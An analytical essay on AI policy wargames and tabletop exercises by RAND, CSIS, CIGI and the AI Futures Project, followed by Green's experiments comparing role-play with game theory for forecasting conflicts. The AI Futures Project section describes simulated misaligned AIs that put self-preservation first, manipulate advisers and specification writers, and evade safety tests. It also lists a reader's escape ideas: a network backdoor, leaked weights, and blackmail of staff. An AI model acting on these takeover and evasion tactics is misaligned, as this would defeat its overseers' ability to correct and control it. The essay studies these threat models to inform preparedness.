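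Another think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), has used an AI agent to play China. In its tabletop exercise on 21 July 2026, set in summer 2027, members of two House of Representatives committees played the US government against the agent. CSIS's *Red Kraken* explains that the agent's makers trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Such an agent can at least respond to the US players' moves, but because it learned from China's past actions, it may be less able to produce moves China has never made.

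Girven describes the aim of RAND's exercises as preparedness rather than prediction, and most of these objections matter less for that aim. If an exercise reveals that a plan is missing, the plan is worth writing even if the simulated crisis never happens. He also calls the sessions a growing empirical base for understanding how people reason about AGI. More sessions alone would not support that claim, because sessions without a Chinese team contain no Chinese decisions, however many are run.

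Smith and colleagues suggest running Robot Insurgency again, either with players who can attribute the attack quickly or with finished playbooks for them to criticise. So far, RAND knows only that officials would like to have fast attribution. It could test whether fast attribution makes them less likely to mobilise against China by randomly assigning groups to play with or without it.

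## Exercises for governments and groups outside the United States and China

RAND's American players could decide what the United States should do, but most governments will have no say in whether Washington or Beijing races for advanced AI, and they will have to live with the result. A two-player matrix and the standard version of Intelligence Rising both leave these governments out. Whether that simplification is harmless depends on how much they can influence the outcome.

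### European cabinets and a model they had funded

RAND Europe ran three sessions for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and Mila (an AI research institute in Quebec). The sessions followed the two-turn Day After format, and RAND says 15 to 20 officials played members of a national cabinet in each.

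In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the company that built it. If ministers act against the company, they admit that they supervised it badly, and they damage an asset they had considered strategic. But they can also pressure the company, because it depends on their support. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safety constraints and open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Pressure on the first company now achieves little, because the criminals can switch to a model that nobody can withdraw.

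RAND says that six issues dominated all three sessions, but lists seven:

- when AI-enabled cyberattacks become a national crisis
- how to act against a company that the state has promoted
- how to manage a model's risks when nobody can reliably evaluate it
- how to prevent the misuse of open-weight models
- how to protect critical infrastructure
- how to use the crisis to improve institutions permanently
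- whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries

The script guaranteed that officials would discuss the state-backed company and the open-weight model, so their trouble with the first issue is more informative. They spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it, and afterwards wanted governments to agree in advance on what would trigger a national response. The Europeans argued about whether the attacks were serious enough to count as a crisis, whereas the American players in Robot Insurgency had argued about who was behind an attack. The Europeans' problem is probably more common, since most cyberattacks are less obviously serious than the one in Robot Insurgency, which killed 26 people on the first day.

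RAND's summary combines the findings from the three sessions, so it doesn't show how German, Dutch and French officials differed. Any differences would matter because the countries have different things to lose. France has a prominent AI developer, Mistral, so a French minister might find it harder to act against a national champion than a minister in a country without one.

The scenario may also have given the officials more power than they would really have. According to *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), Europe hosts only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and its models are 6 to 12 months behind the best. A dangerous new model would therefore probably come from a foreign company whose funding no European government controls. For most European governments, the second turn is closer to the normal situation than the first.

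Even the US government has limited control over who can use such capabilities. After it restricted access to new models from the American company Anthropic in 2026, the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* noted that Chinese models could reportedly do most of what Fable 5, one of the restricted models, could do. American export controls couldn't block access to the Chinese models, but the restrictions could still hurt Europeans who relied on the American models to defend their networks. The German Marshall Fund concluded that these Europeans needed alternatives.

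The officials also wanted their governments to be able to evaluate AI independently, because in the exercise they had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. Britain has come closest to this. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. The institute released its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. It has £360 million of government money, while its American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year. A government can evidently buy expertise without building the most advanced models, but the institute still needed access to Mythos to test it.

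Each European session involved only one government, so no ally could refuse to share intelligence or leak it. An international exercise could include those actions. In October 2026 Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks as financial services become more digital and interconnected. Officials had not set a date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

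### Canadian officials and other countries' superintelligence

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people met in Ottawa for a day to discuss what advanced AI might mean for national security. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet.

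For *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five possible speeds of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possibilities for the number of leading developers (many, two or one). From the 30 resulting versions of 2030, they picked five scenarios. They deliberately favoured extreme cases, which they thought governments were neglecting.

| Scenario | Situation in 2030 | Main danger |
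| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Stall | AI is little better than today, but easier to control and widely used | Misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | AI beats people at many tasks, and AGI may be one breakthrough away | People gradually lose influence over decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more companies or states each control a superintelligence | Catastrophic war |
| Hyperpower | One company or state controls the only superintelligence | Global tyranny |
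| Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence) | Nobody controls the superintelligence | Human extinction |

The workshop held seven discussions, including two on Hypercompetition (one with companies in control and one with states) and two on Hyperpower (one with the United States in control and one with China). Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe no roles, moves or adjudication, so this was a scenario workshop, not a wargame as Lin-Greenberg and colleagues define the term. Some participants proposed that countries with difficult relations with China should jointly press it to accept safe terms for using its superintelligence. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the workshop did not test how it might respond.

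The two Hyperpower discussions differed sharply. Participants who imagined an American superintelligence debated its benefits as well as its dangers, which included a military coup and a nuclear strike by an adversary afraid of falling too far behind. Those who imagined a Chinese one identified no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". They expected an ally's superintelligence to be less threatening. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed the alliance, some suggested that the pragmatic course was "to hope to be on their good side when they develop ASI".

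The facilitators of Intelligence Rising had become more accepting of a Chinese victory after years of watching people play China as cautious, while the Canadians were judging China mainly by its government's record and values. Neither experience shows what China would do with a superintelligence, but the contrast suggests that whether a government chooses a workshop or a role-play could affect how its officials see a rival.

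The Canadians' sense of resignation also came partly from the scenario, which assumed that anyone who controls a superintelligence has "effective omnipotence over any actor that does not". On that assumption, Canada can do almost nothing once another country has one, so its chance to influence events comes earlier. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that if the leading AI powers won't cooperate yet, other governments should lay the foundations for agreements that those powers could join later.

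Cass-Beggs and da Mota list two other versions of Hyperpower, one in which a third country has the only superintelligence and one in which several governments control it jointly through an international organisation. None of the seven discussions was about either version, although a country like Canada might have had most to contribute in the version with joint control. They argue that joint control could protect even the citizens of established democracies. A faction that controlled both a superintelligence and its country's army could ignore the courts and the legislature, but would find it harder to ignore rival military powers that shared control and could retaliate. This argument relies on threats of force between those powers, but such threats could also start the war that the participants feared.

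### Animal advocates in a great-power race

Non-governmental groups have also held exercises. In September 2025 Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the future of animals and other sentient beings, ran a game in Warsaw for 19 leaders of the animal movement. It adapted the game from an exercise by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The players represented governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, campaigners, funders and the media, and played four rounds in three hours.

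The game's scenario began in January 2029, with J.D. Vance as US president. China was introducing Golden Wing, an AI-enabled system for raising caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. After the second round, the organisers announced that American laboratories had developed AGI.

Decisions by the great powers repeatedly overrode the campaigners' plans. In the first round, the US government banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells and was one of the movement's main hopes. Campaigns against Golden Wing in Africa had little effect on consumers because its chicken was cheap and easy to get. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming, and briefly succeeded. Once AGI could replace them, the US government ordered the company to fire them. Some animal groups lost their charitable status. The United States and China agreed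 to pause AI development, but the agreement soon collapsed, and by the last round the two countries were close to a world war.

An earlier run of the animal version had also ended with the two powers heading for conflict. This is only weak evidence that such a race tends towards war, because the same organisers ran both games and people from the animal movement had to guess how presidents would behave. The organisers said that next time they would make players spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race. One participant thought the animal groups had arrived without a proper strategy, so their failure may reflect their preparation as much as their power.

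Outsiders did change some things. When the European Union blocked Golden Wing chicken on regulatory grounds, China offered a cage-free version to get into the European market. The EU also agreed to supply China with chip components, which could affect the AI race. As the danger of war grew, several governments invested in alternative proteins to secure their food supply, which also gave the animal campaigners part of what they wanted.

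A payoff matrix that records only which state wins the race would leave out China's cage-free offer, the clearest success for animals in the game. So whether outsiders matter depends partly on which outcomes someone is trying to change. A rule about imported chicken could matter a great deal to the campaigners even if it had no effect on the race.

### When a third state changes the race

Intelligence Rising left out most governments and groups outside the United States and China because teams that could neither build nor regulate advanced AI had rarely affected the early free-form games.

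A restricted list of actions can't explain that result. Avin and colleagues describe games in which players could attempt anything, and among other things they lobbied governments, broke up technology companies and interfered with the supply of AI hardware. However, the finding that teams without power over AI had little influence on AI is close to circular. It doesn't apply to the EU when the EU regulates a large market, and it may not apply to a country whose factories make something every AI developer needs.

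Players also have to know what power they have. When Avin and colleagues tried the version with fixed teams, many players had some idea what an American president can do, but much less idea what the head of a technology company can do. Someone playing a Dutch trade minister would probably need even more help. The facilitator would again decide the effect of any export ban.

The fixed teams limit what outsiders can do. Other teams can invade Taiwan, but no player represents Taiwan and could use its chip factories as leverage beforehand. Avin and colleagues chose the teams to explore relations between the United States and China and between states and companies, and they acknowledge that the game concentrates on powerful actors. The later games therefore can't show that other countries are unimportant.

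Real AI competition involves suppliers such as the Dutch company ASML, the leading producer of the advanced lithography machines that chipmakers use to print circuits. The United States pressed the Netherlands to stop exporting the most advanced of these machines to China, although ASML objected, according to CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026).

The first matrix, in which both states race, can show what a supplier might do. Suppose a third state makes machines that both A and B need, and that a racing state loses 1.5 points if it is cut off from them.

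| Whom the supplier cuts off | What A does | What B does | Payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | Races | Races | 1, 1 |
| Any state that races | Restrains itself | Restrains itself | 3, 3 |
| Only B, if it races | Races | Restrains itself | 4, 0 |

In the second row, racing alone yields 2.5 instead of 4, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Racing against a rival that also races yields −0.5, less than the 0 from holding back. Each state therefore does best by holding back, whatever the other does. In the third row, A faces no penalty and always prefers to race, while B does better to hold back. The same supplier can thus end the race or let one side win.

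The supplier loses this influence if the penalty falls below 1 point, for instance if B learns to make the machines itself. In the Warsaw game, China responded to American export controls by speeding up its own chip production. The supplier would also have to detect who was racing and be willing to punish its friends. The Dutch case suggests that punishing friends would be hard, since the pressure came from one of the two competitors.

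Defenders of two-player models can fairly reply that each row is still a game between A and B with different payoffs. A modeller could include the Dutch embargo in China's payoffs, but only by knowing beforehand that the Netherlands would always do what Washington asked. In a role-play, a Dutch team might refuse, demand something in return or cut off both sides. The early games give a fair reason to leave out most countries, but not the Netherlands or Taiwan.

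## The AI Futures Project exercise, in which a person plays the AI

In most of these exercises, no one plays the AI. In Intelligence Rising, the AI consists of boxes on the technology tree and a final die roll, and in Robot Insurgency, the rogue agents never communicate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose game was adapted by Sentient Futures for the animal movement, has a person play the AI. That player can lie to the president, offer to help a company with its research, or wait.

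### How the game works

The exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. When the AI researcher Steven Adler took part, a dozen people sat at the table. One played the US president, another his chief of staff, and another the entire AI safety community. People in other runs have played the heads of AI companies, the Chinese government and Europe. Players take free-form actions, and a facilitator adjudicates them.

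Each round lasts half an hour and covers a few months, during which AI improves on a schedule the organisers set beforehand. The schedule comes from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote as a story. Eli Lifland, a co-author, summarises the plot in *50* (2026), an interview on the AXRP podcast. An American company comes close to automating all its coding early in 2027, and China steals its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Within about a year, AI goes from automating coding to outdoing the best humans at every mental task.

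By then there are signs that the company's AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they keep racing, and the AI kills almost everybody in 2030. In the other they slow down by a few months, switch to a safer way of building AI, and avoid disaster.

The exercise starts in April 2027 of this story. The American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any human, and China is running a stolen copy. The project chose this moment because its writers consider the story something like a robust prediction only up to that point. After that, they expect governments to consider extreme moves, so they leave the rest to the players.

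At the start of the exercise, a dice roll or a draw from a range of possibilities determines the AI's goals. The range includes goals that match human values, goals that don't, and mixtures of the two. Because this happens earlier than the safety roll in Intelligence Rising, a misaligned AI can act on its goals all afternoon, possibly without the other players noticing.

The project has run the exercise more than 30 times. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Most runs end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks happen in all of them, an invasion of Taiwan in some, and a third world war in a few. In some runs, the governments pay too little attention and the leading company ends up with the power.

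Earlier runs also helped shape *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that about 25 exercises informed it, while the project's page gives the number as "more than a dozen", with hundreds of participants. The scenario now sets the opening position, the pace and much of the reading for later games, so a new run that resembles *AI 2027* does little to confirm it. Even the early games may not have been independent of the scenario, because Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication.

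### With an AI at the table

Adler's dice rolls turned out badly for the human side. The AI he played wasn't evil, but he was supposed to put its self-preservation first whenever that conflicted with doing right by humanity.

An AI with that ranking is a less obvious danger than one that is hostile to people, because it can be useful and even kind as long as nobody proposes to switch it off. This gives the other players little reason to propose switching it off.

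In *AI 92 Behind the Curve* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz describes playing OpenAI in an earlier run, held at a conference in November 2024, some months before *AI 2027* came out. His company tried to take its worries about alignment to the president, but the woman playing Donald Trump was busy with geopolitics and didn't respond. She had more problems than time, as real presidents do, so the game produced some bureaucratic friction that nobody had written into it.

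That run ended well, which Mowshowitz attributes to a dice roll before the first round that gave the AI goals close to "true morality". The players agreed on a pause at the end, but he thought it was too loose to have worked and expected that a misaligned AI would have prevented a stricter one.

The draw has an advantage over a written scenario because each game can try a different set of goals, while a scenario has to pick one. Lifland told AXRP that the writers gave the goals in their story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. But somebody still has to decide how often a misaligned AI comes up, and that decision will largely determine the share of runs that end in disaster.

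### A cautious America and a cautious China

Two variants of the exercise change who worries about AI. One resembles the plan in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. In this variant, the US government is far more alarmed about AI and far more competent than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, the pause held, and the humans won easily.

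In the other variant, "Optimal China", the Chinese government is the one that is alarmed and competent, and it regards both human extinction and American dominance through AI as unacceptable. Everyone else behaves as the players expect them to in reality. This time the AIs won easily. Even China's economic partners, such as Brazil, would not back its proposal because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

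A player who took part in both runs attributed the difference to what each side could expect without a deal. The United States had more computing power, so it could expect to win the race, at some risk that AI would take over, while China could expect to lose. China would therefore accept almost any American offer that gave it a share of the future, but it had nothing to offer if the United States didn't want a deal.

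Invented numbers can illustrate how lopsided this is. Suppose that winning safely is worth 10 to the leading state, a pause with shared benefits is worth 6 to each side, and losing control of AI is worth 0 to everybody. If the leader puts the chance of losing control at *r*, racing is worth 10(1 − *r*) to it, so it prefers the pause only when *r* is above 40 per cent. The trailing state gets perhaps 1 if the leader wins, so it prefers the pause whatever its estimate of *r*. Whether both sides want a pause therefore depends only on how much the leader fears losing control. That fear could decide the outcome in the first variant, where Washington held it, but not in the second, where Beijing did.

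The success of the American pause is thus close to an assumption of that variant, because the variant provides the geopolitical conditions a pause needs. Lifland says it was hard to find a believable ending for *AI 2027* in which the world slowed down by more than a few months, because those conditions seemed so unlikely. The failure of the Chinese pause is more informative, since it suggests that a competent government can understand the danger, devote itself to preventing it and still fail because a richer rival isn't worried.

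Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, thought China could have played more boldly by pushing hard for a deal early, and he wanted to try the variant again. He also accepted that China was in a difficult position. The game began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China very little time.

Boldness could also mean threats, though Kokotajlo did not say so explicitly. If the American government puts *r* at 10 per cent, racing is worth 9 to it. If China threatens to destroy its data centres, and would do so with probability *s*, leaving it with nothing, the value of racing falls to 9(1 − *s*). The pause is then the better choice if *s* is above one-third. *AI 2040* relies on a related idea, a deliberate regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". In Optimal China, missiles destroyed data centres and the AIs still won, so such a threat does not guarantee a pause.

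Each version was run only once, and the runs may have differed in more than which country was cautious. The AI in Optimal China sought power but respected some ethical limits, and a different draw might have given China's players an easier opponent. But the argument about leverage doesn't depend on the draw, and anyone can check it without playing the exercise.

### Three effects that nobody had listed

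Schelling argued that games are useful because an opponent makes moves the analyst would never have thought of. Optimal China produced three developments that could be examples. Each might be a real discovery, but it might also follow from the scenario's assumptions or repeat something the players had read.

The AIs gained much of their power as advisers. Beyond a certain level of ability, everyone of strategic importance needed an AI adviser to keep up, and the AI player used the humans' quarrels to advance its own goals. This could amount to a takeover even when the AI was very persuasive but not yet superhumanly so. Players could have read most of this beforehand in the racing ending of *AI 2027*, where governments and companies put AIs to work everywhere because they are so capable. Lifland says the AIs there may also be doing "a bit of persuasion".

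The players in November 2024 had also handed decisions to their AIs, so this pattern wasn't simply copied from the published story. Mowshowitz concluded that an AI didn't need to manipulate anyone. It only had to seem helpful and aligned, since anyone who refused to delegate would lose to someone who delegated. But he also found that the outcome depended heavily on when AI became superhumanly persuasive, which is an assumption about technology. The player in Optimal China doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the games.

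One detail of the game is more plausibly a discovery. Companies publish a specification, a document that sets out how their AI should behave. An AI that follows its specification and accepts correction may seem safe even if its underlying values are wrong. In the game, though, such an AI could become dangerous by influencing the people who wrote the specification to rewrite it to suit the AI's values. Readers can recognize this weakness without accepting the game's assumptions about persuasion, and a company can already check how much its staff rely on the model when they revise its specification.

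The second development was a struggle over a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user's request. One of the AI's goals was to follow its specification, so the players used OpenAI's real specification as a reference. The AI player ranked principles such as human rights first and the system prompt second. When a fight for power broke out inside an American laboratory, it mattered who was physically at the computers and could write that prompt.

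*AI 2040* raises the familiar worry that a handful of people, or one, could end up in control of the only army of superintelligences. A power struggle had also occurred in the 2024 game, where Mowshowitz, as Sam Altman, lost control of a merged national AI project to Elon Musk on a die roll and then had to play Musk. The roll decided who won but didn't show how someone could win. The later game showed that access to the text box for the system prompt might be enough, at least with an obedient AI. This finding depends on which kind of AI was drawn for the game, because the prompt would have been worthless with an AI that ignored its instructions. It is still useful, because a company can find out who is able to change its system prompts and how many colleagues would have to agree.

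The third development began when non-nuclear missiles destroyed a large part of the world's computing power. Taiwan became even more important, because each month's new chips now added proportionally more to what was left. For example, if the world's stock of AI chips equalled 30 months of Taiwanese production, a month's output would add about 3 per cent. If missiles then destroyed 80 per cent of the stock but spared the factories, a month's output would add 17 per cent to the six months' worth that remained.

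Strikes on data centres and invasions of Taiwan had both come up before, but the link between them is harder to foresee. Destroying existing chips makes the production of new ones, and therefore Taiwan, matter more. This qualifies the finding by the facilitators of Intelligence Rising that conflict over Taiwan rarely decided a game, because they were considering the loss of new chips while the old ones kept running. The same player pointed out that a much more efficient kind of AI that needed a new type of chip would have the same effect without any missile strikes.

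In all three cases, the game was best at connecting things that players already knew about separately. It gave much weaker evidence of how likely those connections were to matter. In another example, the laboratories' safety tests missed the AI's misalignment in Optimal China because they mainly checked for outrageous actions that this AI, which had ethical limits, would never have taken. People can look for the same weakness in real tests.

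### Can a person play a superintelligence?

Adler acknowledged that he wasn't a superintelligence and that his plans were probably all worse than what one could come up with. The AI started at a level a person could play, but it was supposed to become much smarter than him as the rounds went by.

The people playing the AI have overlooked some of its options. After *AI 2027* appeared, a reader asked why the misaligned AI in the slowdown ending lets its makers catch and restrict it without resisting. The reader suggested that it could have planted a hidden way back into the company's network, let a competitor steal its weights, or leaked damaging facts about the employees who wanted to slow down. One of the writers replied that none of this had happened in the project's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. One reader thought of three moves that a long series of games had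 missed, so a superintelligence could presumably think of many more.

This limitation makes the AI player's wins more trustworthy than its losses. A loss may show only that the humans could beat Steven Adler rather than a smarter AI. If an ordinary person can win with plans invented over an afternoon, a smarter AI should be able to win as well, provided that the facilitator was right about what those plans would achieve. That is a large proviso, because the facilitator decided how well the AI could hack and persuade, and the human defenders had half an hour per round, no staff and no real experts to call.

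Facilitators and players can also fill the gap by assuming that the AI would find a way to win. A participant in a Washington run based on *AI 2027* describes one such case in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*. After the AI went conspicuously rogue, the players shut AI down internationally, even unplugging the servers. That took them a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone, by hacking, manipulation or something they would never think of, so they counted the game as a loss.

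The AI won because the players believed that a superintelligence at large can't be stopped, not because of any move it made in the game. They may have been right, but that belief is one of the main points in dispute. The months it took them to shut everything down are better evidence, since governments could work on reducing that delay whatever they believe about superintelligence. The participant also noticed that the shutdown had removed every AI that might have helped fight the rogue one. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether those AIs would have been trustworthy.

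Anyone who designs a game with an AI team faces the same difficulty. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, by a game designer who had tried a large role-play called The Endgame, calls modelling the AI the hardest question. Three people played the AI in that game, and some players weren't sure whether the team represented a superintelligence or criminals misusing a powerful model. The designer proposes that the AI start weak and become almost unstoppable at a high enough level. That would make the game tense, but an AI victory would show only the effect of that rule.

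The person playing the AI also has to represent an enormous population of AIs. In Optimal China, AIs running on OpenAI's data centres made up about a fifth of the world's AIs at first, and briefly more than half. AIs with different system prompts often came into conflict, and the player had to represent all sides. The project simplified this by concentrating on a few large groups, since the top five controlled roughly 90 per cent of the world's computing power and money. If real AIs are more divided than that, human governments might find allies among them that the game doesn't provide.

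One reader of the designer's proposal suggested letting an online crowd play the AI, because a crowd could take in and do much more than the teams in the room. This would probably produce more moves, but a crowd is still human and would have trouble keeping a secret. Organisers could also have an AI model play the part. Neither option would help with adjudication. A player who had tried both The Endgame and the AI Futures exercise wanted accurate responses to creative strategies, and felt that both games depended on how quickly the game master could improvise. A cleverer AI player would make adjudication harder, because the game master would have to judge plans they couldn't have invented.

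### The timetable

The exercise also takes a position on how fast AI will develop, which critics of *AI 2027* dispute. Kokotajlo and colleagues were less certain than the title suggests. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, but that their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

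The exercise's opening date has still held up fairly well. The project's next review, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), estimates that AI has progressed at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75 per cent, fully automated coding would arrive in mid-2027, only a few months after the exercise begins. Political events have diverged more from the scenario. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority in mid-2026, which the review concludes has not happened. The project also thought major government intervention unlikely this early, but the US government restricted access to some of Anthropic's new models in 2026. By April 2027, the Chinese government may therefore be less involved in AI than the scenario assumes, and the US government more involved.

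The speed of the rise to superintelligence is harder to defend. Lifland told AXRP that the team changed little because making the rise twice as fast or slow would have required too much rewriting. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* has since made very fast rises less likely in the project's model, because a company has to retrain its AI before it can benefit from better software. It also specifies that the forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible.

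A forecast of that kind can't set the pace of AI progress for a whole game about whether governments will slow AI down. Once the players agree to a pause or bomb a data centre, the facilitator has to work out a new pace, and that ruling may decide who wins.

Kokotajlo and colleagues can answer that armies rehearse a war over Taiwan without first proving that it will happen. A fixed timetable is reasonable for studying what people would do if AI developed this quickly, but it limits what the results mean. A treaty that needs two years of inspections can't succeed in a game that allows nine months, however willing the players are, and China's failure to get a pause may have resulted as much from the starting date as from its lack of leverage. The project could separate these two causes by rerunning Optimal China with the same opening position but three years to go.

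## Role-play tested against game theory as a way to forecast

Nobody can yet score the AI exercises as forecasts, because the race they portray isn't over. Kesten Green, a New Zealand forecasting researcher, tested role-play on conflicts that had already ended, so he could compare the players' decisions with the real ones. He also gave the same conflicts to game theorists.

Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, had already tried both methods. In 1999 the government split what remained of its own electricity generator, a competitor of Contact, into three, and Contact had its executives play the managers of the generating companies. Their behaviour in the simulation contradicted their beliefs about the market so sharply that they ignored the results. They then turned to game theory, which one manager called "no help at all", and later learned at some cost that the role-play had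 been right. Green (2002) tells this story in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* to explain why the question needed a proper test. The story is poor evidence by itself, because a company has little reason to talk about a role-play that misled it.

### How the test worked

Green's first study used six real conflicts, each between a few decision-makers with a lot at stake. Forecasters read a description that stopped before the outcome, then chose the most likely decision from a list of three to six. A forecast counted as right if it matched the decision the parties actually made.

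Green compared three groups. Students using their "unaided judgement" read a description of the conflict and picked a decision. Game theorists did the same in their own time. Green emailed 558 of them, and 21 sent back forecasts. The role-players, nearly all of them students, formed groups with one person for each role and acted out the conflict until they reached a decision or ran out of time. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, had collected much of the student data in earlier experiments.

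Participants who recognised a conflict could remember its outcome instead of predicting it. Most of the descriptions therefore disguised the parties, and Green asked participants whether they recognised the events. One game theorist recognised a protest by Dutch artists, so Green excluded that forecast.

### One conflict from briefing to forecast

"Zenith Investment" was really British Steel. A television documentary had followed the company's managers as they decided whether to buy expensive new steelmaking plants, and Green based his description on it. A professor who had taught with the documentary for years, and had worked for one of the managers in it, confirmed that the description was accurate.

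Ten students in each group played the members of the company's policy committee, including a chairman, a finance director and a chief planner. Each student read about one role, then about the situation. They put on name badges and introduced themselves in character. The chairman then set a time and place for a meeting, and the others could lobby each other beforehand. They had between half an hour and an hour, and some complained that this was too short.

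At the end, each group matched its decision to one of three options: buying no new plants, one or two. The real managers had bought two, and 10 of the 17 groups made the same choice. If the groups had chosen at random, the chance of 10 or more matching the managers would have been only about 3 per cent.

Ten of the 18 game theorists predicted that the company would buy no steel plants, four predicted it would buy one, and four predicted two. A seller that relied on their most common prediction would have expected no order, while one that relied on the most common role-play result would have prepared to sell two plants.

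Zenith was the only conflict in which all the parties worked for the same organisation, and its managers were competing for resources and status. This is bureaucratic politics as Allison described it, and the students' success is modest evidence that a role-play can reproduce it. Green doesn't report which arguments persuaded people in the meetings, so the groups may have reached the right answer for reasons that didn't influence the real managers.

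### From six conflicts to five, then eight

Across all six conflicts, game theorists were right 37 per cent of the time, students judging alone 28 per cent and role-playing groups 64 per cent. The game theorists' lead over the students came from one case, "Panalba", in which the board of a drug company had to decide what to do about one of its products. Nobody in the role-play represented the consumers or the regulator. Game theorists were right 84 per cent of the time in this case, and role-players 76 per cent.

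Armstrong's *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002) excluded the Panalba case because it involved no interaction between opposing parties. On the other five conflicts, role-players were right 61 per cent of the time, game theorists 28 per cent and students judging alone 27 per cent, compared with 28 per cent expected from guessing.

Armstrong had a principled reason to exclude Panalba, since he had argued before Green's study that role-play suits conflicts with interaction. But he excluded it knowing the results, and this removed the game theorists' only win. Panalba also suggests that their methods work when a company can pursue its own interest without interacting with another party.

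Armstrong's commentary was one of several the journal printed with the study. Two others, by Paul Goodwin and by Ido Erev, Alvin Roth and two colleagues, suggested that some types of conflict might suit game theorists better than those Green had chosen. In response, Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, identified the types that researchers had preferred in earlier studies applying game theory to real conflicts, and added three conflicts of those types. One was a contest for a shared resource, the water of the Euphrates.

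The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts for all eight interactive conflicts.

| Conflict | Guessing | Students judging alone | Game theorists | Role-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch artists and their government, over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners, over pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
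| A takeover bid for the telephone company CenturyTel | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| British Steel's managers, over new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee and her employer, over her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria, over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and their management, over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

The students' average was 32 per cent in an earlier version of the paper, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), which included three more of their forecasts.

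Role-play beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this happening would be 1 in 256. People who work on conflicts had expected game theorists to do better. Before several talks, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate each method would be, and the median answers were 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for role-playing novices.

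The game theorists' forecasts for single conflicts do not look like guesswork, although their average accuracy does. None of the seven who forecast the CenturyTel takeover was right, while six of eight were right about Iraq and Syria. They evidently had firm ideas about how such conflicts unfold, and these were sometimes badly wrong.

Strict scoring also gives the game theorists no credit for forecasts that were partly right. In the football dispute, 88 per cent of them correctly expected a strike, but they divided evenly between a short, a medium and a long one, and only a long one counted. Green therefore had five people rate every option from 0 to 10 for how useful it would have been as a forecast. The ranking stayed the same, with role-play forecasts averaging 6.6 and the game theorists' 4.3. Picking at random would have scored 4.1.

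### Imagining the other side

Unlike a student judging alone, a role-player takes on someone's point of view and interacts with other people who are doing the same. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested taking on points of view without the interaction. They asked people to think through how each party would see the situation, and then to forecast the decision.

Thinking about the parties' roles without acting them out hardly improved forecasts. Over nine conflicts, 103 second-year students were right 33 per cent of the time, and 27 naval postgraduate students, whom Green and Armstrong counted as experts, were right 31 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time, so most of the advantage of role-play seems to come from the interaction between players.

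The comparison wasn't randomized, because Green had collected many of the role-play results years before he could have assigned people to imagine or to play. Each role-play forecast also came from a group and each imagined one from an individual, so the difference in accuracy might arise because groups forecast better. That looks unlikely, because Green (2003), in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found no sign that experts forecast better when they collaborated.

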